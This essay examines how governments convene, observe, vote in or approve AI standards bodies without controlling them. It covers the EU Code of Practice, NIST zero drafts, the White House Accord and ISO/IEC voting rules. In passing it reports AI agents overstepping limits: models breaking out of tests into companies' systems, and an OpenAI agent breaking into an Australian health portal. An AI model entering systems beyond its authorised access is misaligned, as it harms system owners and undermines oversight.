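# Government participation in AI standards-setting bodies without controlling their decisions

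## What it means to take part without controlling

A standard is a document that records an agreed way of doing something, so that many people can do it the same way. Standards can cover the shape of a USB plug, the gauge of a railway track or the routine by which a company protects its data. Organisations called standards bodies write and maintain these documents. Many of them are private. Their committees, which bring together company representatives, engineers, academics and sometimes consumer groups, debate drafts, and the bodies publish the finished text for anyone to adopt.

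Many bodies already set standards for artificial intelligence. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) lists a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which has issued dozens of AI standards since 2017, as well as European committees, engineering societies and newer consortia. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general models, have their own alliance. Governments want to use the standards these bodies produce, and often want to convene the experts or join them. Whether they can do that and still leave the decisions to the experts depends on what counts as control and on how much force a standard has once it exists.

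### Standards and regulations

ISO's *Consumers and Standards* formally defines a standard as a document, agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, adopt that definition but also cite a looser one from the scholars Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, which covers any rules by which expert bodies prescribe quality or performance, whether in law or only in practice. The looser definition suits AI better because industry consortia and government AI safety institutes now publish benchmarks and guidance that, as Roberts and Ziosi observe, often work much like formal standards although no recognised body has approved them.

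Some standards are technical, such as a procedure for testing whether a model resists attack. Others concern management, such as the steps a company takes after an AI system fails. The word "standard" may confuse lawyers. In legal writing it means a loose test, like reasonable care, that judges apply after the event, while a "rule" is precise and known in advance. Mueller and Yoo point out that a technical standard is much closer to the lawyer's rule.

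The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, part of the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, distinguishes a "technical regulation" from a "standard" by whether compliance is mandatory. Both lay down product characteristics or production methods, but compliance with a standard is voluntary. The same text can therefore move from one category to the other, by several routes, without any change in wording.

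Reference in law is the most direct way to give a standard legal effect. A legislature or regulator names the standard in a rule, and following it becomes either a duty or the simplest way to prove that a duty has been met. The US Office of Management and Budget's *Revised Circular A-119* (2020) directs federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of government standards, unless that would conflict with the law or be impractical. "Impractical" is defined broadly to cover any standard that would fail to serve the agency's needs, and an agency that prefers a government standard on that ground only has to report its reasons.

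Buyers can encourage the use of a standard without legislation. A government department can write the standard into its contracts, and large private buyers can require suppliers to hold a certificate. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that private buyers will have the same influence in AI, because developers sell one model across so many sectors that no single customer has much leverage.

Liability is a slower route. A court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care needs some measure of what careful developers do, and a published standard is an obvious candidate. Mueller and Yoo expect the need to assign responsibility for AI harms to help create demand for detailed specifications.

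The last route is market access. WTO members must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist, unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. A company that ignores an international standard may then find that its export markets require it by law. The exceptions are broad, though, and Roberts and Ziosi note that countries diverge in practice.

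Without any of these pressures, few companies adopt AI standards. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 AI standards experts, who described low adoption of international AI standards, with the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 among the exceptions. The study centred on bias in language models, so it is weaker evidence about safety testing, but it suggests that a government's decision to cite a standard, or to use it in purchasing, may matter as much as anything the standard contains.

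### Consensus

Standards bodies usually say that they decide by consensus, which requires more than a majority but less than unanimity. The usual definition, in Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, requires general agreement, with no sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The process must also have included an attempt to take every party's views into account and to reconcile conflicting arguments.

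Standards bodies determine whether they have reached consensus in different ways. Under the procedures of ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, members of a consensus body vote yes, yes with comment, no with reasons, or abstain, and anyone who votes no should, if possible, offer wording that would resolve the objection. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's core protocols, has no formal members and does not vote. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains that it relies on "rough consensus", in which the chair of a working group asks who cannot live with a proposal, and why. If the group has truly considered an objection and has an answer to it, the chair may declare rough consensus even if the objector is not persuaded, and the objector may appeal. Resnick argues that a proposal with a hundred people for it and five against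 might lack rough consensus, while one with five for and a hundred against might have it. He also concedes that many IETF decisions had become hard to tell from votes.

These details affect how much influence a government's seat gives it. Under the IEC wording, a ministry that counts as an important interest and keeps objecting on a point of substance can hold up a text even though it has only one vote. In a body run like the IETF, whoever judges the objections holds the power, so a government would gain more influence by choosing the chair than by sending many participants.

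OMB adds its own conditions for what counts as a voluntary consensus standards body. The body's process must be open, provide due process and appeals, and be balanced, meaning that no single interest dominates the decisions. The balance requirement applies to an agency as much as to a large company.

### The roles open to a government

| Role | What the government does | Hold on the content of the standard |
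|---|---|---|
| Convener | Calls participants together and sets their task | Shapes the questions, not the answers |
| Observer | Attends and reads documents, sometimes speaks | Persuasion only |
| Voting member | Votes or objects like any other member | One voice, or more where a single objection can stop a text |
| Funder | Pays for staff, meetings or research | None on paper; dependence may create some |
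| Appointer | Chooses some or all of the people who decide | Indirect, and strong if it can also dismiss them |
| Approver | Accepts a finished standard or sends it back | A block; full control if it may also rewrite |
| Purchaser | Writes the standard into its contracts | None directly; it chooses what to buy |
| Regulator | Makes the standard binding, or enforces it | None directly; it can decline the standard or write its own |

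A government often holds several of these roles at once, and the combination can matter more than any single role. An agency may sit on a committee as an ordinary member while the other members know that it will later decide whether to put the resulting standard into a regulation. To address this, OMB encourages agencies to tell the public when they are considering joining a body's work with the intention of using the standard to support significant regulation.

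### A test of control

A body's title is a poor guide to who makes its decisions. Ministers may sign every rule that an "advisory" body writes, and members of an "independent" body may fear its sponsor. Six questions are a better guide.

1. Who sets the questions? A body that may take up only what a minister sends it has lost some freedom, although its answers may still be its own.
2. Who drafts? Committees tend to amend the text in front of them and seldom start again.
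3. Who votes, or, where nobody votes, who judges that the members agree?
4. Who can change or block the result? A power to rewrite goes further than a power to return, because a body that gets its text back still writes the next version.
5. Who can remove the decision-makers, or decline to renew their terms?
6. What happens when the body ignores the government?

Formal control is a legal or written power to write, change, block or reverse the body's decision, or to remove the people who made it. Anyone can look for it in statutes, charters and contracts. Implicit control is influence strong enough to decide outcomes even though no rule grants that power, so it does not appear in those documents. It might arise under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six companies agreed in September 2026 to meet and establish safety standards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants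 Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that the accord creates no regulatory requirement, so any influence the government has over those standards is informal.

The main evidence of whether a government implicitly controls a standards body comes from their disagreements. A body that has gone against its government's wishes and kept its funding, its members and its standard probably makes its own decisions. If the two have never disagreed, an outsider cannot tell whether the body obeys the government or simply agrees with it.

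A government can decide what to use in its own rules without controlling the standards body. When a US agency declines a consensus standard, the standard stays as the body wrote it, and anyone else may follow it. The distinction is weaker when a standard has no effect until a regulator cites it, because the committee will draft with the regulator's likely refusal in mind.

A government can also control one part of a body's work and not another. The trade agreement treats an organisation as a central government body if the government controls it "in respect of the activity in question", so the same organisation could be governmental for one task and independent for another. A body with legal power to enforce a technical regulation can still count as non-governmental under the agreement.

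The same treaty has a small example of convening experts without controlling their conclusions. A WTO panel hearing a trade dispute may set up a group of technical experts and fix its terms of reference. The experts serve as individuals, governments may not instruct them on the matters before them, and officials of the countries in dispute may not be members. Those countries may comment on the draft report, and the experts take the comments into account "as appropriate". The experts reach their own conclusions, but they only advise the panel, and it is easier to leave a decision to advisers than to people whose text will be binding.

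### Two extremes

The Frontier Model Forum is close to the end of the range where governments have the least influence. Mueller and Yoo describe it as a small alliance of leading AI laboratories working on best practices for safe and secure development. Its members choose the topics and write the guidance. A government that dislikes the result can publish something different or pass a law, but on that description it has no way to influence the guidance from inside the organisation.

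Australia has moved towards government control of AI standards. In 2025 its government dropped plans for a dedicated AI Act and relied on existing laws and voluntary standards. It reversed course in July 2026. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that a new Office of AI inside the prime minister's department would draft national AI standards, with a bill due in early 2027. The plan became firmer because of an incident in June, when an OpenAI agent broke into a government portal for health statistics. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not notify the government until September, when it wrote to a general inbox that staff checked once a day.

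On 10 November 2026 ministers announced that the Australian AI Standards would put mandatory duties on frontier AI companies. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's account, lists six: maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, identify and manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, notify the government rapidly of incidents, publish a safety and security framework, and respond to updated standards as the technology changes. A new regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties". According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would carry out the evaluations, so "independent" means independent of the companies. The government has yet to define a frontier AI company or set the penalties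 or a start date.

Despite their name, these would be closer to regulations as the trade agreement uses the term, since companies must comply. A government office would draft them, parliament would vote on them, and a regulator would enforce them. No outside body would have its own text for ministers to accept or refuse. Outside bodies could still supply material, but the government would choose what to borrow. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee recommended alignment with international standards where appropriate.

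### Why leave the decision to the body, and why not

The usual reason for leaving decisions to standards bodies is expertise. The people who know how to test a frontier model mostly work in or near the companies that build them, and governments that have chosen technology for themselves have sometimes chosen badly. Mueller and Yoo cite the Clipper Chip, hardware that the US government promoted in the 1990s to standardise encryption that law enforcement could open. Few adopted it, the researcher Matt Blaze exposed serious flaws, and the government abandoned it within a few years. When a voluntary standard fails like this, the damage is limited because users can switch to a rival, but a mandate would force everyone to use the flawed standard.

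The evidence on speed is mixed. Mueller and Yoo argue that private bodies respond faster than legislatures because they are closer to the technology. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees named the pace of AI as one of the main difficulties for the established bodies, and Roberts and Ziosi conclude that these bodies should handle settled, "trailing-edge" questions and leave new technical ones to more agile partners. Both claims can be true, since standards bodies may move faster than legislatures but more slowly than AI laboratories. Mueller and Yoo also recount that the web pioneer Tim Berners-Lee grew tired of the IETF's pace in the mid-1990s and founded a separate body for web standards.

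Political independence matters because a test of whether a model is dangerous stops being useful if ministers can change the result before an election or a trade negotiation. It also helps a body's standards gain acceptance abroad. The WTO Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade counts a body as international only if its membership is open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members, so a committee that answers to one government is at a disadvantage in getting other countries to adopt its work.

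One weakness of this approach is accountability. Voters cannot remove a committee as they can a government, and they may not even learn who wrote the text. Roberts and Ziosi found very little public data on which organisations proposed a given standard or helped draft it. A second weakness is enforcement, which was a factor in Australia's reversal. Kimberlee Weatherall, a professor at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that voluntary standards "aren't doing a lot". A third is capture, a body's steady bias towards the interests of one group, usually the companies its standards bind. Mueller and Yoo, who favour private standards, acknowledge that the people with the deepest expertise often have interests that differ from the public's.

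They answer that every real institution has faults, and that standards bodies should be compared with actual regulators, not ideal ones. That is fair, but they mostly compare private standards with traditional regulation. The harder choices lie between the two, where a government convenes, funds or approves, and a standards body writes the standards.

How much a government should leave to the body also depends on the kind of question. OMB tells agencies that standards for terms, units and methods of measurement ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards that involve more subjective factors. A safety test for a frontier model includes both kinds of standard. Experts should decide how to measure whether a model can help someone break into a power company's network, since that is largely a question of method. But the case for an elected government having the last word is much stronger when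 deciding how much of that ability is too much for release, because that is a choice about the risk the public should bear.

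## Convening a body and setting its questions

A government that convenes experts to write a standard decides beforehand whom to invite, what to ask them and how much time to allow. It may also supply staff and a first draft. None of these choices gives it formal control, because it still cannot write or block the final standard, but they do narrow what the members are likely to agree on, some of them a great deal.

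### The steps of convening

A convener decides whose objections count when it chooses whom to invite, and it can make consensus easier to reach by leaving out likely objectors. In August 2026 the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to clear up confusion about the regulation of frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller AI labs were unhappy.

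A body's mandate states the questions it must answer. A narrow mandate can exclude a subject without anyone arguing against it. In 1962, the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz called this a second face of power, because whoever keeps an issue off the agenda wins without a vote. The Super Intelligence Force, the group of senior officials that coordinates US AI policy (the administration now calls AI "super intelligence"), set such a mandate recently. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the force commissioned a risk report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology at its first meeting, on 15 October. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and model control and accountability. The advisers can reach their own conclusions in those areas, but the force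 did not ask them about jobs or children's use of chatbots.

A mandate can also contain part of the answer. If a government asks experts how developers should test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, the experts can choose the method, but their mandate doesn't cover whether developers should stop building such models.

Short timetables favour participants with paid staff, who can read a long draft and respond within a fortnight. They also favour the existing draft, because a committee with a month left will amend a text it might have replaced given a year. The secretariat, the staff who organise meetings and circulate papers, has a less visible influence. When several hundred comments arrive, it summarises them for the drafters, who may never discuss a point the summary omits.

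That leaves the first draft and the closing date, which work together.

### Why the first draft and the fallback matter

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published a simple model of agenda-setting in 1978 that shows how much a convener can gain by writing the draft. Suppose a committee is deciding how many weeks of outside testing a model needs before release, and current rules require none. The member whose vote decides the matter wants six weeks, and the convener wants twelve. If the committee can only accept or refuse the draft, the convener can propose eleven weeks and get nearly everything it wants, because the deciding member prefers eleven, which is five away from six, to zero, which is six away. If members can amend the draft freely, they will settle on six, and the convener gains nothing by writing it.

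Let *m* be the outcome the deciding member wants and *q* the fallback if the committee agrees on nothing. The member accepts any proposal *x* for which |*x* − *m*| ≤ |*q* − *m*|. If *q* is laxer than *m*, the strictest proposal that can pass is 2*m* − *q*.

A body that works by consensus has to satisfy the most reluctant of its important members instead. If that member wants two weeks and the fallback is still zero, nothing above four weeks will pass. But if the convener can impose twelve weeks when the talks fail, the same member will accept anything up to twelve. A convener that controls the fallback may therefore have more influence than one that writes the draft.

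The model leaves out that real committees argue about many things at once and can ask for another draft. It also assumes that everyone knows what the fallback is, but in AI policy people often don't.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers to health, safety, rights or society. The Act leaves the method open and provides for a code of practice that describes how to meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that follows it can use it to show compliance until a harmonised standard covers the same duties.

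The AI Office, part of the European Commission, convened the participants through an open call in the summer of 2024. Nearly 1,000 joined the opening meeting on 30 September, including companies, academics, campaigners and national officials. The Office divided them into four working groups and appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, among them Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marta Ziosi, co-author of the interview study of AI standards described in the previous section. The chairs wrote the text. Participants could comment on drafts and speak at meetings but did not vote.

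The Act had already set most of the questions by listing the subjects that a code must cover at a minimum. The chairs could work out what the duties involved, but the Commission kept two related questions for itself. In July 2025 it published guidelines on which companies count as suppliers of general-purpose models and therefore have these duties, and a template for the summary of training data that each supplier must publish.

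The chairs published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, and the final code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the date set in the Act. Participants had two weeks to comment on the November draft. The comment period for the December draft ran over Christmas to 15 January.

Developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, separate from the working groups. The Act makes a similar distinction, letting the AI Office invite model suppliers to participate while civil society groups, academics and others "may support the process". One practical reason to treat developers differently is that a voluntary code achieves little if they refuse to sign it. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, complained in April 2025 that the workshops gave large AI companies privileged access to the drafters.

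The first draft listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The third moved it to a list of additional risks for developers to consider, and civil society groups objected. Under the final code, every developer that signs the safety chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The number of safety and security commitments fell from 16 in the third draft to 10 in the final code, but the duties are not necessarily weaker, since one commitment can absorb another.

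The treatment of discrimination looks more like a response to developers than the result of an instruction from the AI Office. But the chairs may have changed their minds on their own, and comparing the drafts cannot show which explanation is correct.

About two dozen companies had signed the code by 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

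On the same day, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate. If the code had been late or inadequate, the Commission could have written common rules itself. Developers had a reason to agree on a code, because its failure would not have freed them from the duties. The deadline also put pressure on the Commission. It received the final text only 23 days before the duties took effect, and a rejection would have left companies with legal duties and no agreed way of meeting them.

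### NIST's zero drafts

In March 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, announced a pilot project to produce "zero drafts" of standards. A zero draft is so called because it comes before a standards committee's own first draft. NIST staff choose a topic after asking the public for suggestions, write a preliminary text and collect comments. NIST then submits the text as a proposal to a private standards body, whose committee can amend, replace or drop it.

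NIST gave two reasons for the project. First, private committees take a long time to get from an idea to a text, and a thorough starting document could save them time. Second, a small company or a university researcher may be unable to afford years of committee meetings but can send NIST a few pages of comments.

The early topics included documentation for datasets and models, and methods for testing AI systems. In July 2025 NIST published an extended outline of the testing draft and took comments on it into September. In its first half-year the project produced outlines for discussion but no finished standard. An outline still has to become a full draft, and a private committee has to adopt the draft and reach consensus on it. So far, the pilot illustrates a method but provides little evidence that it works.

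NIST probably has more influence than the Romer and Rosenthal model implies. In that model, NIST would gain little because the committee can amend the draft freely and NIST doesn't control what happens if the committee rejects it. But the zero draft becomes the committee's starting text, and members are least likely to reopen its definitions and structure. If a zero draft defines "evaluation" as something a developer does before release, a committee could spend months on how to evaluate before anyone asks about monitoring after release.

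Under this method, a text written by government staff could also pass through a private body with few changes and return to agencies as the kind of private standard they are supposed to prefer under federal policy. Whether that would be a problem depends on how hard the committee had worked on the text. A published comparison of the zero draft with the final standard would help outsiders judge.

### The White House Accord

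In the summer of 2026, AI models broke out of tests and into real companies' systems. On 29 September, President Trump had lunch with technology executives at the White House, which led to the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

The government chose the guests for the lunch, but a company wrote the first draft of the pledge. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation involving Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. According to *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg had sat next to the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner the week before. He then discussed principles with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and sent a draft to the other executives before the lunch, and Huang gathered support. Two people familiar with the meeting told Politico that Huang and administration officials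 had helped shape the text. The officials were at most amending a draft by one of the companies concerned, whereas NIST writes a draft itself and private experts amend it.

Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* gives the four layers of controls in full. Each company should:

1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways;
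2. give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
4. set up an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company acts on them.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed alongside Trump. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign. Both companies had signed the EU code, which Meta had refused to sign.

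The four layers set out who checks whom, with little detail on what counts as passing. The National Law Review points out that the Accord sets no qualifications for auditors, specifies no test methods and does not require the results to be published. A company may choose and pay its own auditor. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that this leaves developers free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

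The signatories are supposed to fill some of these gaps, because they also promised to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices" on safety. This promise makes the Accord relevant to standards-setting, and it is worded more firmly than the rest. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former US investment-screening official, notes that the companies "believe" each firm "should" adopt the four layers but say that they "will" meet. That reading is a little harsh, since the closing lines, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), add that the companies "are committed to doing this". The meetings may also cause legal trouble, since competitors who set standards together face antitrust risk, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing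 *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

The Accord had no timetable at first. On 3 December 2026 members of the Super Intelligence Force met the six companies, with SpaceX attending as xAI's parent, and the White House announced dates. CNA (2026) lists them:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the external auditor |
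| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls on their models in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet and review compliance |

These dates make the Accord easier to check, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. They do less to establish common standards, because the "minimum internal standards" might be one text for all six companies or six separate ones. The White House's statement, as CNA reports it, does not make clear which. The force has 120 days from its launch in October to report on AI's risks and on what the government should do, so its report is due in February 2027. By then the companies should already have their minimum standards, and officials who want something different will have to argue against finished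 texts.

### How much each convener decided

| | EU Code of Practice | NIST zero drafts | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Anyone who answered an open call, with extra workshops for developers | Anyone may comment; then the private body's own members | Executives whom the White House invited |
| Who set the questions | EU lawmakers, in the AI Act | NIST, after public suggestions | Mainly the companies |
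| Who wrote the first draft | Independent chairs whom the AI Office chose | NIST staff | Zuckerberg |
| Who settled the final text | The chairs | The private body | The signatories, with some help from officials |
| What happens without agreement | The Commission may write common rules | The private body writes its own text, or none | Existing law stays as it is |

The EU had the most say over the questions and the most control over the fallback, but people outside the Commission wrote the answers. This is a fairly good example of convening a body without formally controlling it, although the AI Office picked the chairs. NIST decides more of the initial wording than the AI Office did but has the least control over what happens next.

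The White House decided the least about content, so the Accord does best of the three at limiting government control of experts. But companies made the decisions that the government left alone, both choosing the questions and writing the answers. The EU's open call at least brought academics and campaigners into the discussion. The Accord's standards meetings include neither, although the force has separate instructions to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

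### The objection that the government's role is undefined

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, generally prefers private rules to public ones. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by Cato, Londono (2026) calls the Accord "in many ways a positive step" but adds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. One open question is what the government will do, since the National Law Review notes that the Accord puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator who wants stronger safeguards, complained about this gap when Trump named the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force. "We still do not know what authority this new role will have," he said, and he asked whether it would include developing safety standards (MeriTalk, *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*).

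When the government's role is undefined, it can turn out to be large. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone, and access returned 19 days after the order. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the government never published its criteria and negotiated the terms for lifting the order in private. The order came before the Accord, but nothing in the Accord rules out another. A company drafting a safety standard with the other signatories might reasonably wonder whether meeting the standard would protect its products from a similar order.

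Because the Accord does not define the role of officials, the government can still get involved, but companies and the public cannot tell what officials may do. One defense of this omission is that a convener should have a small role, so the silence is deliberate, or at least harmless. If the Accord had given an agency the power to approve the companies' standards, the government would have moved from convening to something much closer to control.

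A better reply is that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could enforce companies' public promises. The FTC already has legal authority to act against businesses that deceive consumers, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the force. Companies would still decide the content of the standards, since the FTC would check only whether a company had kept its word. This works better for precise promises than for vague ones. The FTC could easily act against a company that falsely claimed to have an external auditor, but a promise of "robust" controls would be harder to enforce because the word could mean almost anything.

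The role may also be unfinished. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and chair of the force, said after its first meeting that it had set out a "protocol and path" for implementing the Accord, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* summarizes his comparison with finance, where the Federal Reserve and the securities regulator developed risk models with companies in the sector. The comparison suggests a larger role than convening, because both agencies can make binding rules.

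Leaving the government's role informal causes problems when the government changes. The Biden administration obtained its own set of voluntary AI commitments from companies in 2023. After the 2024 election, FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* asked 16 signatories whether they would keep them, and only some explicitly said yes. The commitments had prompted some companies to publish progress reports, but no institution existed to maintain them as the officials who had convened the companies left office. The Accord's standards meetings have the same weakness. A short public document could fix part of it by stating whether officials attend, whether they may object to a draft, whether they see the auditors' reports, and who calls the next meeting.

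## Seats, votes and the right only to observe

Other bodies have written rules that settle what the White House Accord leaves open about the role of officials. Some let officials only observe, while others give them a veto. The name of a seat can be misleading. In the main international AI committee, a country that joins as an "observer" can vote on a finished standard. The US government has no vote there.

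### What a government gains from each seat

An official with observer status who reads the drafts knows months ahead what a standard will require and which clauses the members disputed, which can help a ministry prepare its own rules. Some observers may also speak. For example, the British Treasury sends a representative to the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates. The representative can explain the government's tax and spending plans, but Parliament gave the representative no vote when it made the committee independent in 1998.

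An adviser with a right to a reply has a stronger position, because the body must respond to the advice and explain any refusal in writing. The body still decides, but the government can contest its reasons in an appeal or in public, and a body with weak reasons may prefer to accept the advice.

A vote adds a small formal say. Suppose a committee has 31 members, and the other 30 are each as likely to vote yes as no. Under simple majority, the government's vote changes the result about one time in seven, when the others split 15 to 15. If a text needs two-thirds, the vote changes the result about one time in 36. The British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed this measure of voting power in 1946. It leaves out the discussions members have before they vote, where an official who persuades five colleagues gains far more influence than a single vote provides.

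A national delegation votes on behalf of a whole country. Its value to the government depends on who instructs it, and in many countries someone other than the government gives those instructions.

### The American rules for federal staff

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 put the federal preference for private consensus standards into law. It also requires agencies to consult the bodies that write these standards, and to take part in the work when that serves the public interest and fits the agency's mission and budget. Under the current version of Circular A-119 (OMB, 2016), officials who attend at government expense on an agency's behalf need its authorisation. They should take part "on an equal basis with other members", which includes debating, chairing if the members choose them, and voting at every stage unless the law or their agency forbids it. Taking part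 does not mean the agency endorses the result.

The rules used to be tighter. OMB's *Circular No. A-119 Revised* (1998) told agencies to send no more people than they needed to represent their concerns. Officials "must not dominate" a body or take part in its internal management, such as choosing salaried staff and setting their pay. Agencies could not make their support depend on the outcome. The 2016 rules on participation contain none of these limits. They encourage officials to take leadership posts, and they cite a Justice Department opinion that federal employees may sit on a body's board, despite a conflict-of-interest law, if the board takes part in setting standards. They keep the instruction to avoid undue influence and the appearance of it, but change "must" to "should".

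ASTM International, a private standards body, counted more than 1,400 people from federal agencies on its technical committees in 2016. Where each organisation has one vote, an agency gains no votes by sending more officials, though they can do more of the drafting. Some American committees also limit the votes of each interest group. OMB asks agencies on the same committee to present a single position where feasible, so several departments may argue for the same position and vote the same way.

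Neither version of the circular defines undue influence. An official who threatened a committee member would clearly break the rule. It is harder to judge the common case, in which officials say that their agency will not cite a draft in its regulations, because this both gives members useful information and puts pressure on them. OMB's wording gives no way to separate the two. Outsiders cannot ask a court to decide, because the circular creates no enforceable rights. Restraint therefore depends on the agency's managers and the standards body's own procedures.

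The circular, which OMB still listed in May 2026, covers federal staff who join AI committees. In February, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began an initiative on standards for AI agents, systems that can act with some autonomy. The initiative's aims include "industry-led" standards and US leadership in international bodies, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The circular allows both, provided that officials win any leadership posts under each body's ordinary procedures.

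These rules don't fit the Accord's meetings well. OMB wrote them mainly for open and balanced consensus bodies, and a meeting of six companies is neither open nor balanced. The circular also encourages agencies to take part in other standards work, but "equal basis" means little in a group that has published no rules on who may speak or vote. If officials began seeking the group's advice regularly, federal advisory committee law might also apply.

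### Who votes in the international AI committee

The international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). Its members are national standards bodies, one for each country. ISO lists the American body, ANSI, as the committee's secretariat.

ANSI is a private non-profit organisation. A separate US advisory group works out the American position, and INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* lists IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and Lockheed Martin among the group's participants. A federal agency that joins is only one member, so an official who wants the United States to vote against a draft must first persuade a group that includes companies whose products the standard may cover.

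Britain and Germany also send private bodies. China's member is a state agency, and Japan's belongs to the economy ministry. Singapore's IMDA, a government agency, lists a participating membership in SC 42 in *Participation in international standardisation*. Each country has one vote, but a Chinese or Japanese ministry can probably decide how its country votes, while an American department can only argue for its preference.

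The rules come from the ISO/IEC Directives. ISO (2026) announced that a single new edition would replace the separate ISO, IEC and joint-committee supplements on 5 October 2026. Under this edition, published by ISO/IEC (2026), a national body chooses its status in each committee:

- A participating member must vote on every formal question and contribute to meetings. If it misses a required ballot, or skips two meetings in a row while supplying no experts, it gets a reminder and can then lose its status for at least a year.
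- An observing member receives the documents, may comment and may attend. It has no vote inside the committee.

An observing seat carries more influence than it appears to. Committees must respond to all comments, including those from observing members, and any national body may vote in the last two ballots, whatever its status in the committee.

International organisations and other outside groups can obtain liaison status, which carries no vote. The European Commission has category A status, the fuller kind, and can nominate experts to the working groups that write the drafts. The European Parliament has category C status and takes part only in working groups. The Commission's lack of a vote matters less because each of the EU's 27 member states has its own national body. Together, these bodies could cast far more votes than the United States, although the Commission cannot order them to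 vote the same way.

### How a text passes or fails

A new project needs support from two-thirds of the participating members that vote. In a committee with 17 or more participating members, at least five of those supporters must also promise to provide experts to work on it. A government therefore cannot start a standard without support from other members.

A working group then writes a draft, the national bodies comment on it, and the chair judges whether the members have reached consensus. A persistent objector has less power than the formal definition of consensus suggests, because under the current directives sustained opposition is also "not akin to a right to veto". The committee's leaders must try in good faith to resolve the objection, but if they fail they may record it and carry on. The objector can appeal. If consensus on a revised draft is in doubt, the leaders may treat a two-thirds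 vote of the participating members as sufficient.

The draft then goes to all national bodies for a 12-week enquiry vote. To pass, it must meet two conditions:

1. at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour;
2. no more than one-quarter of all votes, from participating members and everyone else, are against.

Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes submitted without technical comments, so a ministry that dislikes a text for political reasons has to find a technical objection.

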